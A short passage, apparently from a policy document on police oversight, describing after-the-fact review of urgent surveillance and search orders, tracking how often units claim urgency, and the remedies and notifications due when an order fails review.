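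An agency can discourage units from claiming urgency to avoid a check by giving every urgent order the full review afterwards, as in the table, and by comparing how often each unit claims urgency. If an order fails the later review, officers should stop any surveillance that is still running, return what they took, and tell the judge who approved the order. If a home has already been searched, the person who lives there should also be told, unless that would endanger someone or ruin an investigation that rests on other evidence.
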